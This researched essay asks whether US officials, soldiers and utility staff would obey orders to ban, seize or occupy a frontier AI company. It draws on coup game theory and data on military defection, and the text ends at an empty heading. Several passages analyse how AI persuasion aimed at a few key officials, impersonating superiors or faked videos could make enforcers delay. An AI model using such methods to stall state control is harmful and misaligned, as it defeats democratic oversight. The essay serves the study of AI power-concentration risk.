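# Whether soldiers and officials would obey orders to move against an AI company

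## The argument and what an order against an AI company would involve

A few private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the world's most capable AI models. Some people who study AI worry that the leaders of one of these companies might one day use their models to take power from an elected government, or might defy it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this worry about his own industry in a January 2026 essay. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments because they control large data centres, know best how to use the models and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

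The usual answer is that the state would stop an AI company because only the state has an army and police. This assumes that many people would do as their superiors told them, and in time. They include cabinet members, agency lawyers, police officers, commanders, soldiers and perhaps a technician at a power company. Each of them is an enforcer, meaning anyone whose action the state needs to carry out a coercive order. An order against the company can be anything from a ban or a search warrant to the occupation of a data centre.

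### The monopoly on force

The sceptical argument is that the state can defeat an AI company by physical force. However clever an AI model is, it runs on chips in buildings, and somebody else can switch off the power lines that supply them. The people who run the company live in houses and are subject to the courts. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and several hundred thousand police officers, while the company has security guards who may carry weapons only because the state lets them. To win, the state needs only to get a few dozen armed people into a building, which it can do without out-arguing the company or understanding its technology.

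The state also has strong reason to act early. Ben Thompson made this case bluntly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, during a 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic over military uses of its models. He argued that the United States cannot allow an independent power structure to grow up on its soil, and that "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it". He granted that current models do not rival the US military, but if anything this helps the sceptic, because the state can act while it is still much stronger than the company. Noah Smith concluded in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a company with a weapon powerful enough to rival the military must either submit to the state's monopoly on force or try to overthrow the state.

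The idea of a monopoly on force comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines a state as a community that "(successfully) claims" to be the only rightful source of violence in its territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. The word "successfully" makes the monopoly a matter of fact, so it can hold at one time and fail at another. If a company ignored a lawful order and nothing happened to it, the claim would have failed in that instance, however large the state's army.

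### The people who do the forcing

Thompson's "ones with guns" runs together the officials who decide to use force and the people who hold the weapons. Weber kept them apart. Lasting rule, on his account, requires a loyal staff and control of the material equipment that the staff use. The staff obey partly because they think the rule legitimate and partly for pay and honour, which they fear to lose. As for the equipment, the modern state has taken it into its own hands, so that a soldier no more owns the tank than a factory worker owns the machine. (That condition could weaken too, if police and armed forces came to depend on one company's AI, a possibility that Planned Obsolescence's *could a company overpower nations* takes seriously.)

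The idea is much older than Weber. In the sixteenth century, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that four or five close supporters keep a tyrant in power, rather than weapons. He wrote that their own archers had killed more Roman emperors than their guards had saved. David Hume made the point more carefully in *Of the First Principles of Government* in 1741. He argued that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

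According to Hume, people obey because they believe that government benefits them all, that the one they have is as good as any they could easily put in its place, and that it has a right to rule. They also obey out of fear, but that fear depends on other people's obedience, since a ruler acting alone could overpower few people. Someone who wanted enforcers to stall could therefore try to convince a colonel that the order will harm the country, that the president has no right to give it, or that the other colonels have already decided to wait.

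The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, turned the observation into a theory of resistance. He argued that rulers draw their power from the cooperation of others, so it shrinks when officials refuse instructions and when soldiers and police "become lax in inflicting repression" or mutiny. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, answers the objection that a ruler can shoot people who withdraw their cooperation by arguing that somebody has to do the shooting, so the ruler also needs the consent of police, soldiers, prison guards and executioners.

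This reply weakens the sceptic's case less than Sharp's followers might think. Sharp himself insisted that non-cooperation works only when it is widespread and lasts through punishment, because rulers can deal with isolated refusers one at a time, usually with the help of others who stay loyal. He had in mind large populations with a grievance against their rulers, and a company in dispute with an elected government may have no such support. Hume, after all, was surprised by how easily people obey. The reply shows that enforcers can refuse, but how often they do, and whether anyone could make them refuse more often, are empirical questions.

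### From a ban to an occupation

Sending in the army is the last of many steps a government could take against an AI company, and each step requires different people. The head counts in the table are rough estimates based on how such orders ordinarily work, and an error of a factor of three would not matter much.

| Order | Legal basis in the United States | Who must act | Rough number of people |
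|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use, or withdrawal of a permit | Procurement and licensing rules | A cabinet secretary or agency head, agency lawyers, contracting officials | 10–50 to issue it, thousands to apply it across the government |
| Order to supply or reallocate services | Defense Production Act | The president or a cabinet secretary, agency lawyers, prosecutors if the company refuses | 10–50 |
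| Court injunction | The courts' power to issue orders and punish contempt | Government lawyers, a judge, US marshals if the company disobeys | 5–30 |
| Search and seizure | A warrant that a judge grants on probable cause | Prosecutors, a judge, federal agents, computer specialists | 30–150 per site |
| Cut in power supply | Emergency powers over electricity, of doubtful reach | Energy officials, managers and control-room staff at the utility, a field crew | 10–40 per site |
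| Military occupation | Insurrection Act | The president, the defence secretary, the chain of command, an infantry company or battalion | 150–800 per site |

The upper rows involve no force. They work because companies normally comply with official orders, and force becomes an issue only when a company does not. In several rows, the decisive people are private employees. As Stratechery notes, Anthropic relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for its cloud computing, so an order to those three firms, carried out by a few engineers, might achieve as much as sending soldiers. Shutting a company down can still be complicated, because it may run its models at many sites, some of them abroad. Data centres also have backup generators, and a few have their own power plants. A model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can also sit on a server that nobody thought to seize.

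The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for the national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers. Officials regularly use the first, which gives the government priority over other customers for something a company already sells. Under the second, the president can force a company to accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on almost any conditions. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers products that a company does not make, such as a model retrained without its safety restrictions. Refusal carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein thinks a company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can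 sometimes grant within days.

Congress wrote that act to make companies supply goods and services, so it is poorly suited to shutting one down, although the word "facilities" might let a president assign a company's computing capacity to someone else. The last extension Rozenshtein knew of ran through September 2026, and any later order would depend on Congress renewing the act.

Using troops raises a separate problem, because the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops into a state at its government's request, or without a request when rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas and a mob blocked a federal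 court's order to desegregate a school in Little Rock. Dwight Eisenhower used the act to send in about a thousand paratroopers, who followed the order, and the pupils got into the school.

Goitein (2022), in *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, describes the law as vague and rarely used, and says it grants broad but not unlimited power. Scholars dispute how broad that power is. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, find substantial limits on the president in the Act's drafting history. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that any court deciding whether to defer to the president must consider that history. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, considers the existing powers outdated and open to abuse, and proposes a single modern statute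 with judicial review. A company's refusal to obey an injunction would be an unusual case of insurrection, but the Act's language about obstructing federal law could perhaps cover it, more plausibly after marshals had tried and failed to enforce the injunction.

### Lawful orders, unlawful orders and the ground between

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and a court martial can imprison those who wilfully disobey. They must also refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and a court can punish those who obey them. An order is manifestly unlawful if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that it was unlawful. Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, argued that he had acted on orders, but the highest military court upheld his conviction in 1973.

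Almost no order against an AI company would look like that. "Secure this building and let nobody touch the servers" does not sound like a crime, even if a judge later decides that the president had no power to give the order. When an order's legality is unclear, the law strongly favours obedience. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and a soldier who refuses one is guilty if the judges later decide that it was. A soldier who obeys has a good defence unless the order was obviously illegal.

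Civilian officials are freer than soldiers to refuse orders. US law protects federal employees from reprisal if they refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation, and the ordinary penalty for disobedience is losing their job. But their professional ethic favours obedience. Weber held that the honour of civil servants lies in objecting to an order they think wrong and then, if the superior insists, carrying it out as though they agreed with it.

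An enforcer can still ask questions. A commander can request the order in writing. An agency's lawyers can spend a week on whether the Defense Production Act covers a given demand, and their doubts would be sincere, since experts disagree. So someone could slow an order down by raising a doubt that takes ten days to resolve, without having to prove the order illegal. AI persuasion, meaning text, speech or conversation that an AI system generates and that changes what people believe or do, could raise many such doubts. Impersonating a superior could also be a way to issue a false order to stand down.

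### Four responses, and why delay is enough

Enforcers who receive an order can obey it, even reluctantly. They can hesitate, delaying while they wait for information, legal cover or a sign of what others will do. They can drag their feet, for example by going to the data centre but taking nine days to list the equipment. Or they can defect, by refusing openly or by joining the other side. The personal risk varies because open refusal is easy to prove, whereas foot-dragging looks much like ordinary incompetence and hesitation may be what the regulations require. Colleagues often cannot tell which of these they are watching, and since each enforcer's choice depends partly on what the others seem to be doing, one unit's delay can spread.

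The plotters of a military coup need some soldiers to seize the palace and arrest the president, and the coup fails if every soldier stays in barracks. A company defying the state only needs soldiers to stay in barracks, at least for a while. It does not have to win anyone's loyalty or ask anyone to commit treason. Its task is therefore easier than the plotters', which is the main reason to doubt that the state's advantage in weapons would decide the outcome.

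The delay helps the company only if it can use the time, though. It might move its model weights abroad, win an injunction of its own or strike a political bargain. If its position is no better after two weeks, the hesitation has done little more than set the state back by two weeks. A company that wanted to govern, rather than just be left alone, would also eventually need people to carry out its own orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats a loyal AI workforce as a risk because even dictators have so far had to rely on other people.

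The sceptic can fairly reply that the order would need few soldiers. If an occupation takes 150 soldiers and the first unit stalls, the president needs only one willing unit among the army's hundreds of others. Persuasion aimed at soldiers in general would therefore have to work on nearly all of them. It would make more sense to concentrate on the few people through whom every version of the order must pass, such as the president's lawyers, the defence secretary and two or three generals. That is targeted influence, an attempt to sway named people using what is known about them. Those people are also the best advised in the country and the hardest to replace without anyone noticing.

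Soldiers ordered to move against an AI company would mostly lack the strongest known motive for refusal, horror at killing their own people. Most of what historians know about soldiers who refused orders comes from confrontations with crowds. A soldier ordered to fire on demonstrators expects to kill someone, and may see neighbours or relatives among them. A large data centre may have a few dozen people on site at night, mostly technicians and guards, who would probably leave when told to. Many soldiers would not care about the company. *A Year Later* (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026) describes a report's warning that deployments for domestic policing produce escalation and disillusionment, but those troops were policing American streets, which is very different from guarding a server hall.

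Even without a crowd to confront, soldiers and officials might have other reasons to refuse. They may use the company's products every day, and the hospitals and banks in their home towns may use them too, so switching off the servers could seem more harmful than leaving them on. They may also have to take the danger that justifies the order on trust, if it lies in what a model could do next month. And if the company could bring ten thousand supporters to its gates, the soldiers would have to confront a crowd after all.

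## What game theory says about when enforcers obey

An officer ordered to occupy a data centre has to guess what other people will do. If the rest of the brigade moves and the president stands by the order, staying in barracks could end the officer's career. If the others stall and a court later rules against the government, an officer who went in may have to answer for it almost alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps to show which of these fears is likely to decide the officer's choice. The closest models deal with coups and the repression of protest, and not all of their logic applies to a move against a company.

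### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asked why some military coups succeed and others collapse within hours. Most earlier writers had treated a coup as either a battle or an election. In the battle view, which the strategist Edward Luttwak made famous, the side with more speed, secrecy and tactical skill should win. In the election view, officers back the side they think is right, so the more popular side should win.

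Singh thought that neither view matched how officers decide. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) explains that the two sides in a coup want to rule the country, not wreck it in a civil war, so they are reluctant to use much force and usually give up once they seem to be losing. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had mattered little. They had backed whichever side seemed likely to win, partly out of self-interest. Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that they were also unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

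Singh therefore described a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition, in which everyone "has an incentive to do what others are doing". Game theorists illustrate the version he used with a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Each would rather do what the other prefers than go out alone. An officer may similarly prefer the government but still go along with the junta, because the worst outcome is a fight between colleagues.

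So the plotters' main task is to convince everyone that they have already won. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that this is why they seize the main television or radio station and announce "we have already succeeded". Commanders who hear the announcement know that the other commanders have heard it too. This makes it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A staged meeting of senior officers also creates common knowledge, since everyone in the room can see that nobody objects. Generals, unlike lieutenants, can call such a meeting, which may help explain why coups led by generals succeed more often.

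Critics of the book mostly accept this mechanism but think Singh gave loyalty too little weight. Orbach points to Japan in 1936, where undecided officers were leaning towards a revolt until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered its suppression. In that case, officers' beliefs about legitimacy determined what they expected of each other. Rabinowitz suspects that plotters' messages are often convincing only because soldiers already consider the regime illegitimate. She also notes that in a Ghanaian coup attempt of 1967, which Singh treats as evidence for his theory, the plotters controlled the message but loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested them.

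A bigger difficulty for this question is that in a coup two sets of officers give orders, so soldiers are unsure who is in charge, whereas an AI company commands no troops. When an elected president sends an order down the normal chain of command, almost every soldier expects almost every other soldier to obey it. Under coordination theory, soldiers would then probably obey, unless the chain itself splits, for example because the president and the courts give contradictory instructions.

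### When a commander acts

A small example shows how much certainty a commander needs. Suppose many units have orders to take part in an operation against a company, and one commander is deciding whether to act or wait. The payoffs, on an arbitrary scale, are as follows.

| | The operation goes ahead | The operation collapses |
|---|---|---|
| The unit acts | gains b | loses c |
| The unit waits | loses p | neither gains nor loses |

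Here b includes praise, promotion and the sense of having done one's duty, c includes disgrace and possible prosecution, and p is the punishment for staying behind. Let q be the commander's estimate of the probability that the operation will go ahead. On average, acting is then worth qb − (1 − q)c and waiting is worth −qp, so acting is better when q is greater than c/(b + c + p).

With b = 1, c = 3 and p = 2, the threshold is 3/6, or 0.5, so the commander acts if the operation seems more likely than not to go ahead. If fear of later prosecution raises c to 6, the threshold rises to 0.67. If c stays at 3 and harsher punishment for waiting raises p to 5, the threshold falls to 0.33. A government can therefore get commanders to obey even when they doubt the operation will go ahead, by punishing waiting more harshly.

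The example assumes that no unit is decisive alone, which suits a large operation better than a small one. If this unit's participation would raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, the commander would act even if the chance without it were only a little over 0.3, instead of 0.5. A captain whose soldiers could secure the whole building alone would hardly need to think about the other units. But the captain might still worry that the operation could fail once the soldiers are inside, if a judge blocks it or the president backs down.

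The formula does not specify what determines q. Suppose the operation needs 60 of 100 units. If every commander expects about 90 to move, q is close to 1 and they all act, but if every commander expects about 30, q is close to 0 and they all wait. The soldiers, their pay and the law are the same in both cases, and only the commanders' expectations differ.

Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, analyse this problem for a regime that faces a rebellion. Their model has a large group of opponents, who choose whether to rebel, and a large group of adherents, who choose whether to support the regime or desert it. The regime survives if its underlying capacity and the support of its adherents together outweigh the rebellion. An adherent's threshold has the same form as the one above. It is the loss from backing a regime that falls, divided by the sum of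 that loss and the gain from backing one that survives. If adherents expect the regime to be fragile, fewer of them support it, which makes it fragile.

Game theorists get a definite prediction out of such a circle by assuming that nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is. Everyone sees the same public signal, such as a news report, and a slightly different private one, such as the mood in their own unit. Each person uses both to work out what others with slightly different information will probably do. Under some conditions this leaves a single tipping point, but if the public signal is very precise, the two self-fulfilling outcomes return. Malis and Smith (2022), who study how a foreign power's diplomatic support affects a rebellion, describe this as a standard result. So even an observer with excellent public information about a standoff might be unable to predict how it would end.

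### An order as a chain

The threshold applies to people who act side by side, but many of the people carrying out an order against a company act one after another. A government lawyer clears it, the defence secretary signs it, a general plans it, a colonel passes it on and a captain leads soldiers into the building. If each of these five people is 95 per cent likely to comply, and their decisions are independent, the order has a 77 per cent chance of getting through (0.95⁵). If each is 80 per cent likely to comply, which is still a high rate, the chance falls to 33 per cent.

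This makes the state look weaker than it is, because it can replace people who refuse. If the state can replace each refuser once, with someone who also complies with probability 0.8, a link fails only when both people refuse. Each link then holds with probability 0.96 and the whole chain with probability 0.82. But replacing people delays the order. It goes through without any refusals in 33 per cent of cases, goes through late in 49 per cent and fails in 18 per cent. If it takes three days to find and brief a replacement, the company gains at least three days in about half of all cases.

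Real refusals would be correlated, since the five people would read the same news and perhaps the same legal opinions. In the extreme case, either all five comply or all five refuse. The order is then carried out 80 per cent of the time even without replacements, but replacing those who refuse no longer helps, because their replacements share their doubts. A scandal that shocked the whole government would therefore be more likely to stop the order than scattered refusals would.

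Someone trying to stop an order would do better to focus on one person in the chain than to spread the effort across everyone. Suppose that each of five people has a 0.95 chance of obeying, and that persuasion can lower those chances by a total of 45 percentage points. Spreading the reduction evenly lowers the order's chance of getting through from 0.77 to 0.47, while concentrating it on one person lowers that chance to 0.41. The difference is small, and influencing one person may be much easier than influencing five, but a president can also deal with one stubborn official more easily than with several.

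At the bottom of the chain, the state needs only one willing unit, so the odds favour it. If ten units could each occupy the building and each has only a 30 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 97 per cent. But that figure also assumes that the units decide independently. If all ten commanders are watching one another and waiting for someone else to go first, none of them may act.

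### Rulers and their agents

A ruler who relies on security forces has what economists call an agency problem, because the forces have their own aims and the ruler often cannot see how hard they are trying. *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) models a ruler who gives a security chief a budget. The chief secretly decides how much to spend on protecting the regime and keeps the rest. If the regime falls, the chief loses some fraction of the money kept, but the remainder is safe, perhaps in a foreign bank.

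In the model, the chief's effort depends heavily on how much the chief stands to lose. If a ruler with total wealth of 1 sets a budget of 0.8, a fully competent chief who would lose everything in a collapse does best to spend 0.4 on protection. If 40 per cent of the money is safe abroad, spending falls below 0.07, and if more than about 44 per cent is safe, the chief spends nothing. An American general with a secure pension would resemble the chief with money abroad. So would an official who hoped to work for the AI company later, which is more worrying. But the ruler in the model cannot detect or punish shirking, whereas an army can court-martial an officer who ignores an order.

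*Functionaries of Repression* (2025) models how civilian officials decide whether to suppress protests, focusing on whether their superiors can recognise disobedience. Officials who disagree with the regime's goals defy orders when they can claim that nobody could have controlled the protest, and they do so more often when they know more than their superiors. Russian data from 2017 and 2018 support the model. Disobedience would be even easier to hide in a data centre, because few ministers could tell whether a technician really needed nine days to shut down a cluster safely. In the threshold example, being able to hide disobedience lowers p, because the state cannot easily punish disobedience it doesn't recognise.

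These two models concern single agents. In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu add the agents' beliefs about each other. They show that once dissent is powerful enough, repression can become a coordination game in which agents who expect their colleagues to disobey will disobey too. A leader who foresees this becomes less likely to give the order. Dragu and Lupu call this the "logic of expectations" and distinguish it from restraint based on fear of sanctions or moral norms. They find that it has the most potential to restrain repression in regimes between democracy and dictatorship.

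A company with a few hundred staff and no popular following would not meet the condition of powerful dissent, because it would not threaten the government's survival as a mass uprising does. An individual soldier would therefore have little reason to expect others to disobey. Soldiers' expectations about each other would become relevant if the company had allies in Congress, supporters in the streets or control of services the government could not do without.

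Leaders can also influence these expectations. *Repressive agent defections*, a formal model from 2019, treats repression partly as a signal to a leader's own forces. By cracking down, a leader can make losing power look less likely than it is, which deters agents from changing sides. By this logic, a government that expected a confrontation with a large AI company might first publicly enforce an order against a smaller one.

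A military strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, so a ruler who faces a serious threat seems to have to risk either defeat or a coup. This problem is called the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue, however, that strong outside threats make the military more loyal, because officers who overthrow the government must then defeat its enemy themselves. They attribute the risk of disloyalty to uncertainty about how severe the threat is.

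This would be reassuring in the case of an AI company if everyone agreed that the company was dangerous. Officers who thought it was about to seize power would have little reason to topple the only government that could organise resistance. But officers might well disagree about the danger, for instance because it depended on what an unreleased model could do, and the company would have a strong incentive to keep them uncertain.

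The original dilemma also gives soldiers only one way to be disloyal, a coup. A 2022 model in the American Political Science Review lets them defect instead of fighting the challenger. Soldiers who defect do not have to face the challenger afterwards, as they would after a coup, so a strong threat no longer guarantees their loyalty. Their choice then depends largely on how they expect to live if the challenger wins. A company that only wanted the government to leave it alone could credibly promise that nothing would change for the army, but that promise would be much harder to make for a company that wanted to rule and had machines that could replace soldiers.

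### What persuasion could change

Each term in the threshold example corresponds to one of an enforcer's beliefs. Someone could try to change any of these beliefs, and the state can push them in the opposite direction.

| Belief | What a persuader might argue | Effect in the example | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is legitimate (b) | "This will harm the country" | b falls from 1 to −1, threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 | Explain the danger and show the legal basis |
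| Acting is safe (c) | "You will be prosecuted for this" | c rises from 3 to 6, threshold rises to 0.67 | Issue written legal opinions, promise pardons |
| Waiting is costly (p) | "Nobody will blame you for checking" | p falls from 2 to 0.5, threshold rises to 0.67 | Set a deadline and punish the first person to miss it |
| Others will act (q) | "The other brigades are staying put" | q falls, threshold stays at 0.5 | Show units that are already moving |

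In this example, telling an officer that a delay is excusable has as much effect as doubling the fear of prosecution, and it is probably the easier argument to make, because careful officers do check unusual orders. But it is also easy for the state to counter, because a superior can remove most of the excuse by repeating the order by telephone and setting a deadline of noon.

Beliefs about legitimacy matter less than one might expect unless they are very strong. A commander who is 95 per cent sure that the operation will go ahead will still act when b is −1, despite thinking the order wrong. That commander refuses only when b falls below about −1.8, where obeying would feel nearly as bad as the punishment for staying behind. If it would feel just as bad (b = −2), the threshold reaches 1, and no amount of confidence that the others will act is enough. An order to fire on a crowd may well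 lower b that far for soldiers, but an order to guard servers probably would not.

The last term, q, differs from the others because a change in it can cause further change. A commander's fear of prosecution moves only that commander's own threshold, but when several commanders visibly hesitate, everyone who sees them lowers their own estimate of q, and some of those people then hesitate too. However, q is probably also the hardest of the four terms to change at the start of a confrontation. It begins near 1 in an army that normally obeys, and a persuader would have to lower it by almost half before the commander in the example hesitated.

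### Private and public messages

A private message goes to one person, who does not know who else has received something similar. One advantage is that the sender can play on what they know about that person, such as a colonel's earlier brush with an inquiry or a lawyer's published doubts about the Defense Production Act. Another is that the state may never find out about the message and so be unable to answer it. Conversational AI makes it possible to produce many such messages with little effort. How well they work is a separate question for experiments.

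Private messages do little to change what people expect of each other. Suppose an AI system talked separately with ten thousand soldiers and convinced each of them that an order was foolish. Each soldier might still expect the others to carry it out, and so carry it out too. To stop the operation, the soldiers would have to learn of each other's doubts, through a show of hands, a leaked poll or a group chat where everyone could see the replies.

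A public message can have the opposite effect and stop even people who don't believe it. Suppose a fake video shows a well-known general refusing to deploy. Staff officers who can call the general learn within minutes that it is fake, but they may still hesitate if they expect captains and sergeants to believe it. Tyson and Smith find this pattern in their model, where public information "serves to coordinate as well as inform". Well-informed people respond to it as strongly as badly informed people do, because they need to match what the others do.

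Social media falls between the two kinds of message. Singh told On the Media in 2016 that Twitter is good at spreading information but "it spreads it privately", since readers cannot be sure who else has seen a post. He thought it would matter more as it became more like broadcasting and reached very many people quickly. But broadcasting has lost some of its power. Luttwak wrote in the preface to *Coup d'État* (2016) that plotters no longer gain much by seizing the radio station, partly because even a very small country may have a dozen. Orbach concludes that neither side in a modern coup can silence the other, so each will try to make the other's news look fake.

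A state has some advantages in that contest. It can put the president and the service chiefs on every channel at once, and it can order thousands of officers into meetings where each sees the others accept their instructions. Singh explained that a general's appearance on television is persuasive because viewers assume nobody would take such a risk without expecting to win. Convincing fakes weaken that inference for both sides, but an officer who no longer trusts a video can still use a secure telephone line or talk to a superior in the same room, and the state controls both.

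However, delay may be all the company needs, and officers who doubt that an order is genuine have a good reason to wait until someone confirms it. A deception can also keep working after it is discovered. According to Gallopin, in *If a Dictator Rises, Protest, Even Armed Resistance, Won't Work*, a rebel officer in Tunisia's 2011 uprising won over two units by pretending to act on orders. His colleagues stayed with him after they learned he had lied, because by then leaving would have meant risking a fight with him. An impersonator outside the army would not pose that risk to the units it deceived, so they could resume the operation once they found out.

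The company's most effective public message might be a real injunction against the operation, issued by a federal judge. Every enforcer would hear of it and know that the others had heard too. It would make them more afraid of prosecution, give them an excuse to delay and lead them all to think the operation was less likely to go ahead, and the government could not dismiss it as a fake. The government's best reply would be another public message, such as an emergency ruling from a higher court. Until that came, even loyal commanders would have reason to wait.

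## What the statistics on coups and uprisings show

Singh's coordination theory predicts that a coup announced by a general should succeed more often than one announced by a captain, because more officers will believe a general who claims to have won. Political scientists have listed several hundred coup attempts since the Second World War, and generals did succeed much more often. Other researchers have counted how often armies refused to put down mass uprisings, a situation somewhat closer to that of an officer ordered to move against a company.

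### Coups and the rank of their leaders

Many recent studies start from the list of coups in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet coup of August 1991 therefore failed, because it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. The list leaves out rumours and unexecuted plots, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Older lists contained many mistakes or used looser definitions, and Powell and Thyne could confirm only 73 of the 882 doubtful events in them.

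Powell and Thyne have since extended the data to 29 August 2026, when soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours and lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490 attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, is broader and lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies that never reached an attempt. About half of attempts succeed in both datasets, but the Cline Center's share falls to 41 per cent if conspiracies count as failures.

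According to Orbach, Singh found in his own list of attempts between 1950 and 2000 that the chance of success rose with the leaders' rank. In *Revolutions and the Military*, Koehler and Albrecht (2019) sorted 475 attempts since 1950 by whether the plotters belonged to the military's leadership. Elite officers succeeded in 156 of 199 attempts, or 78 per cent, and officers from outside the leadership in 80 of 276, or 29 per cent. The elite did better in every five-year period from 1950 to 2014. The recent failed coup in Niger fits the pattern, since the alleged plotters included junior officers and frontline soldiers, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

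Rank is hard to code. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, presents a rival list of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020, which she compiled with Bastian Herre. They count a colonel as a senior officer if the country's army has no generals, and they exclude retired generals from the military group. But no plausible recoding would close a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

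Part of that gap may reflect caution, though. Generals can consult each other before they act and often wait until nearly everyone agrees, so many of their weaker plans never become attempts. A captain who consults widely, by contrast, risks arrest. The 78 per cent therefore reflects both generals' authority and their ability to pick the right moment.

In a dispute with an AI company, the government would normally start with the generals on its side. A few captains who refused to move would be in much the same position as junior coup plotters and, judging by past coups, would usually lose. But if the service chiefs held back, a president would have to rely on lower-ranking officers to bypass them, and such efforts fail about 70 per cent of the time in the coup data. The analogy is loose, because a president has legal authority that a rebellious major lacks.

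### How often armies refuse to put down an uprising

Aurel Croissant and his colleagues at Heidelberg University study what they call the dictator's endgame, a mostly non-violent mass protest that an autocrat can survive only if the military is willing to disperse it. Croissant's BTI Blog post *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame* reports that the team found 40 such episodes between 1946 and 2014. The military cracked down in 19 of them and abandoned the ruler in the other 21, shifting its loyalty in 15 and staging a coup in six.

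"Loyalty shift" covers both joining the opposition and staying in barracks, as the East German army did in 1989. Croissant's summary does not separate the two, which makes it less useful here because an AI company would need soldiers only to stay in barracks.

Soldiers obeyed in the 19 crackdowns, but the leader still lost office in 12 of them, mostly because allies inside the regime turned against him. When the military shifted its loyalty, the leader fell within a year in every case but one. Securing a data centre might take soldiers an afternoon, whereas a ruler facing half a million people in the streets needs them to keep obeying for weeks while his political support declines.

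Koehler and Albrecht instead looked for protests against autocrats that drew more than 50,000 people or 3 per cent of the population, lasted at least a week unless repression or a resignation cut them short, and crossed social groups. They found 77 between 1945 and 2014. Officers attempted a coup in 22 of them and succeeded every time. Members of the military leadership led 18 of those coups. There was no coup in the other 55 cases, even though the ruler looked weak. Koehler and Albrecht think that officers often prefer to wait out an uncertain situation. The two teams sometimes classify the same event differently. For example, the Heidelberg group counts Romania in 1989 as a loyalty shift, while Koehler and Albrecht count it as a coup.

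*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Campaigns did better when part of the security forces defected to them, but it is hard to know how much the defections helped, because soldiers also tend to join campaigns that are already winning.

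Chenoweth later helped code such campaigns year by year. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) used these data for 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. Some part of the security forces openly changed sides in 22 per cent of the campaign-years for which the outcome is known.

| Source | Cases | What the forces did |
|---|---|---|
| BTI Blog | 40 mostly non-violent uprisings against autocrats, 1946–2014 | Cracked down in 48%, stayed in barracks or joined the opposition in 38%, staged a coup in 15% |
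| Koehler and Albrecht | 77 mass uprisings against autocrats, 1945–2014 | Staged a coup in 29%, did not in 71% |
| Dworschak | 592 campaign-years with a known outcome, 1981–2006 | Some unit openly changed sides in 22% |

The 22 per cent figure exaggerates how much of a force defects, because a year counts even if only a single police unit joins the opposition. But it also leaves out every soldier who stalled, lost the paperwork or deliberately aimed high. Neu (2021), who studied anti-authoritarian campaigns between 1950 and 2011, lists inefficient compliance as the mildest form of military disloyalty, followed by open disobedience, demands that the dictator resign and joining the opposition. The statistics capture the last three far better than inefficient compliance. None of these datasets gives a rate for foot-dragging or records how long an order took to carry out.

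### What predicts defection

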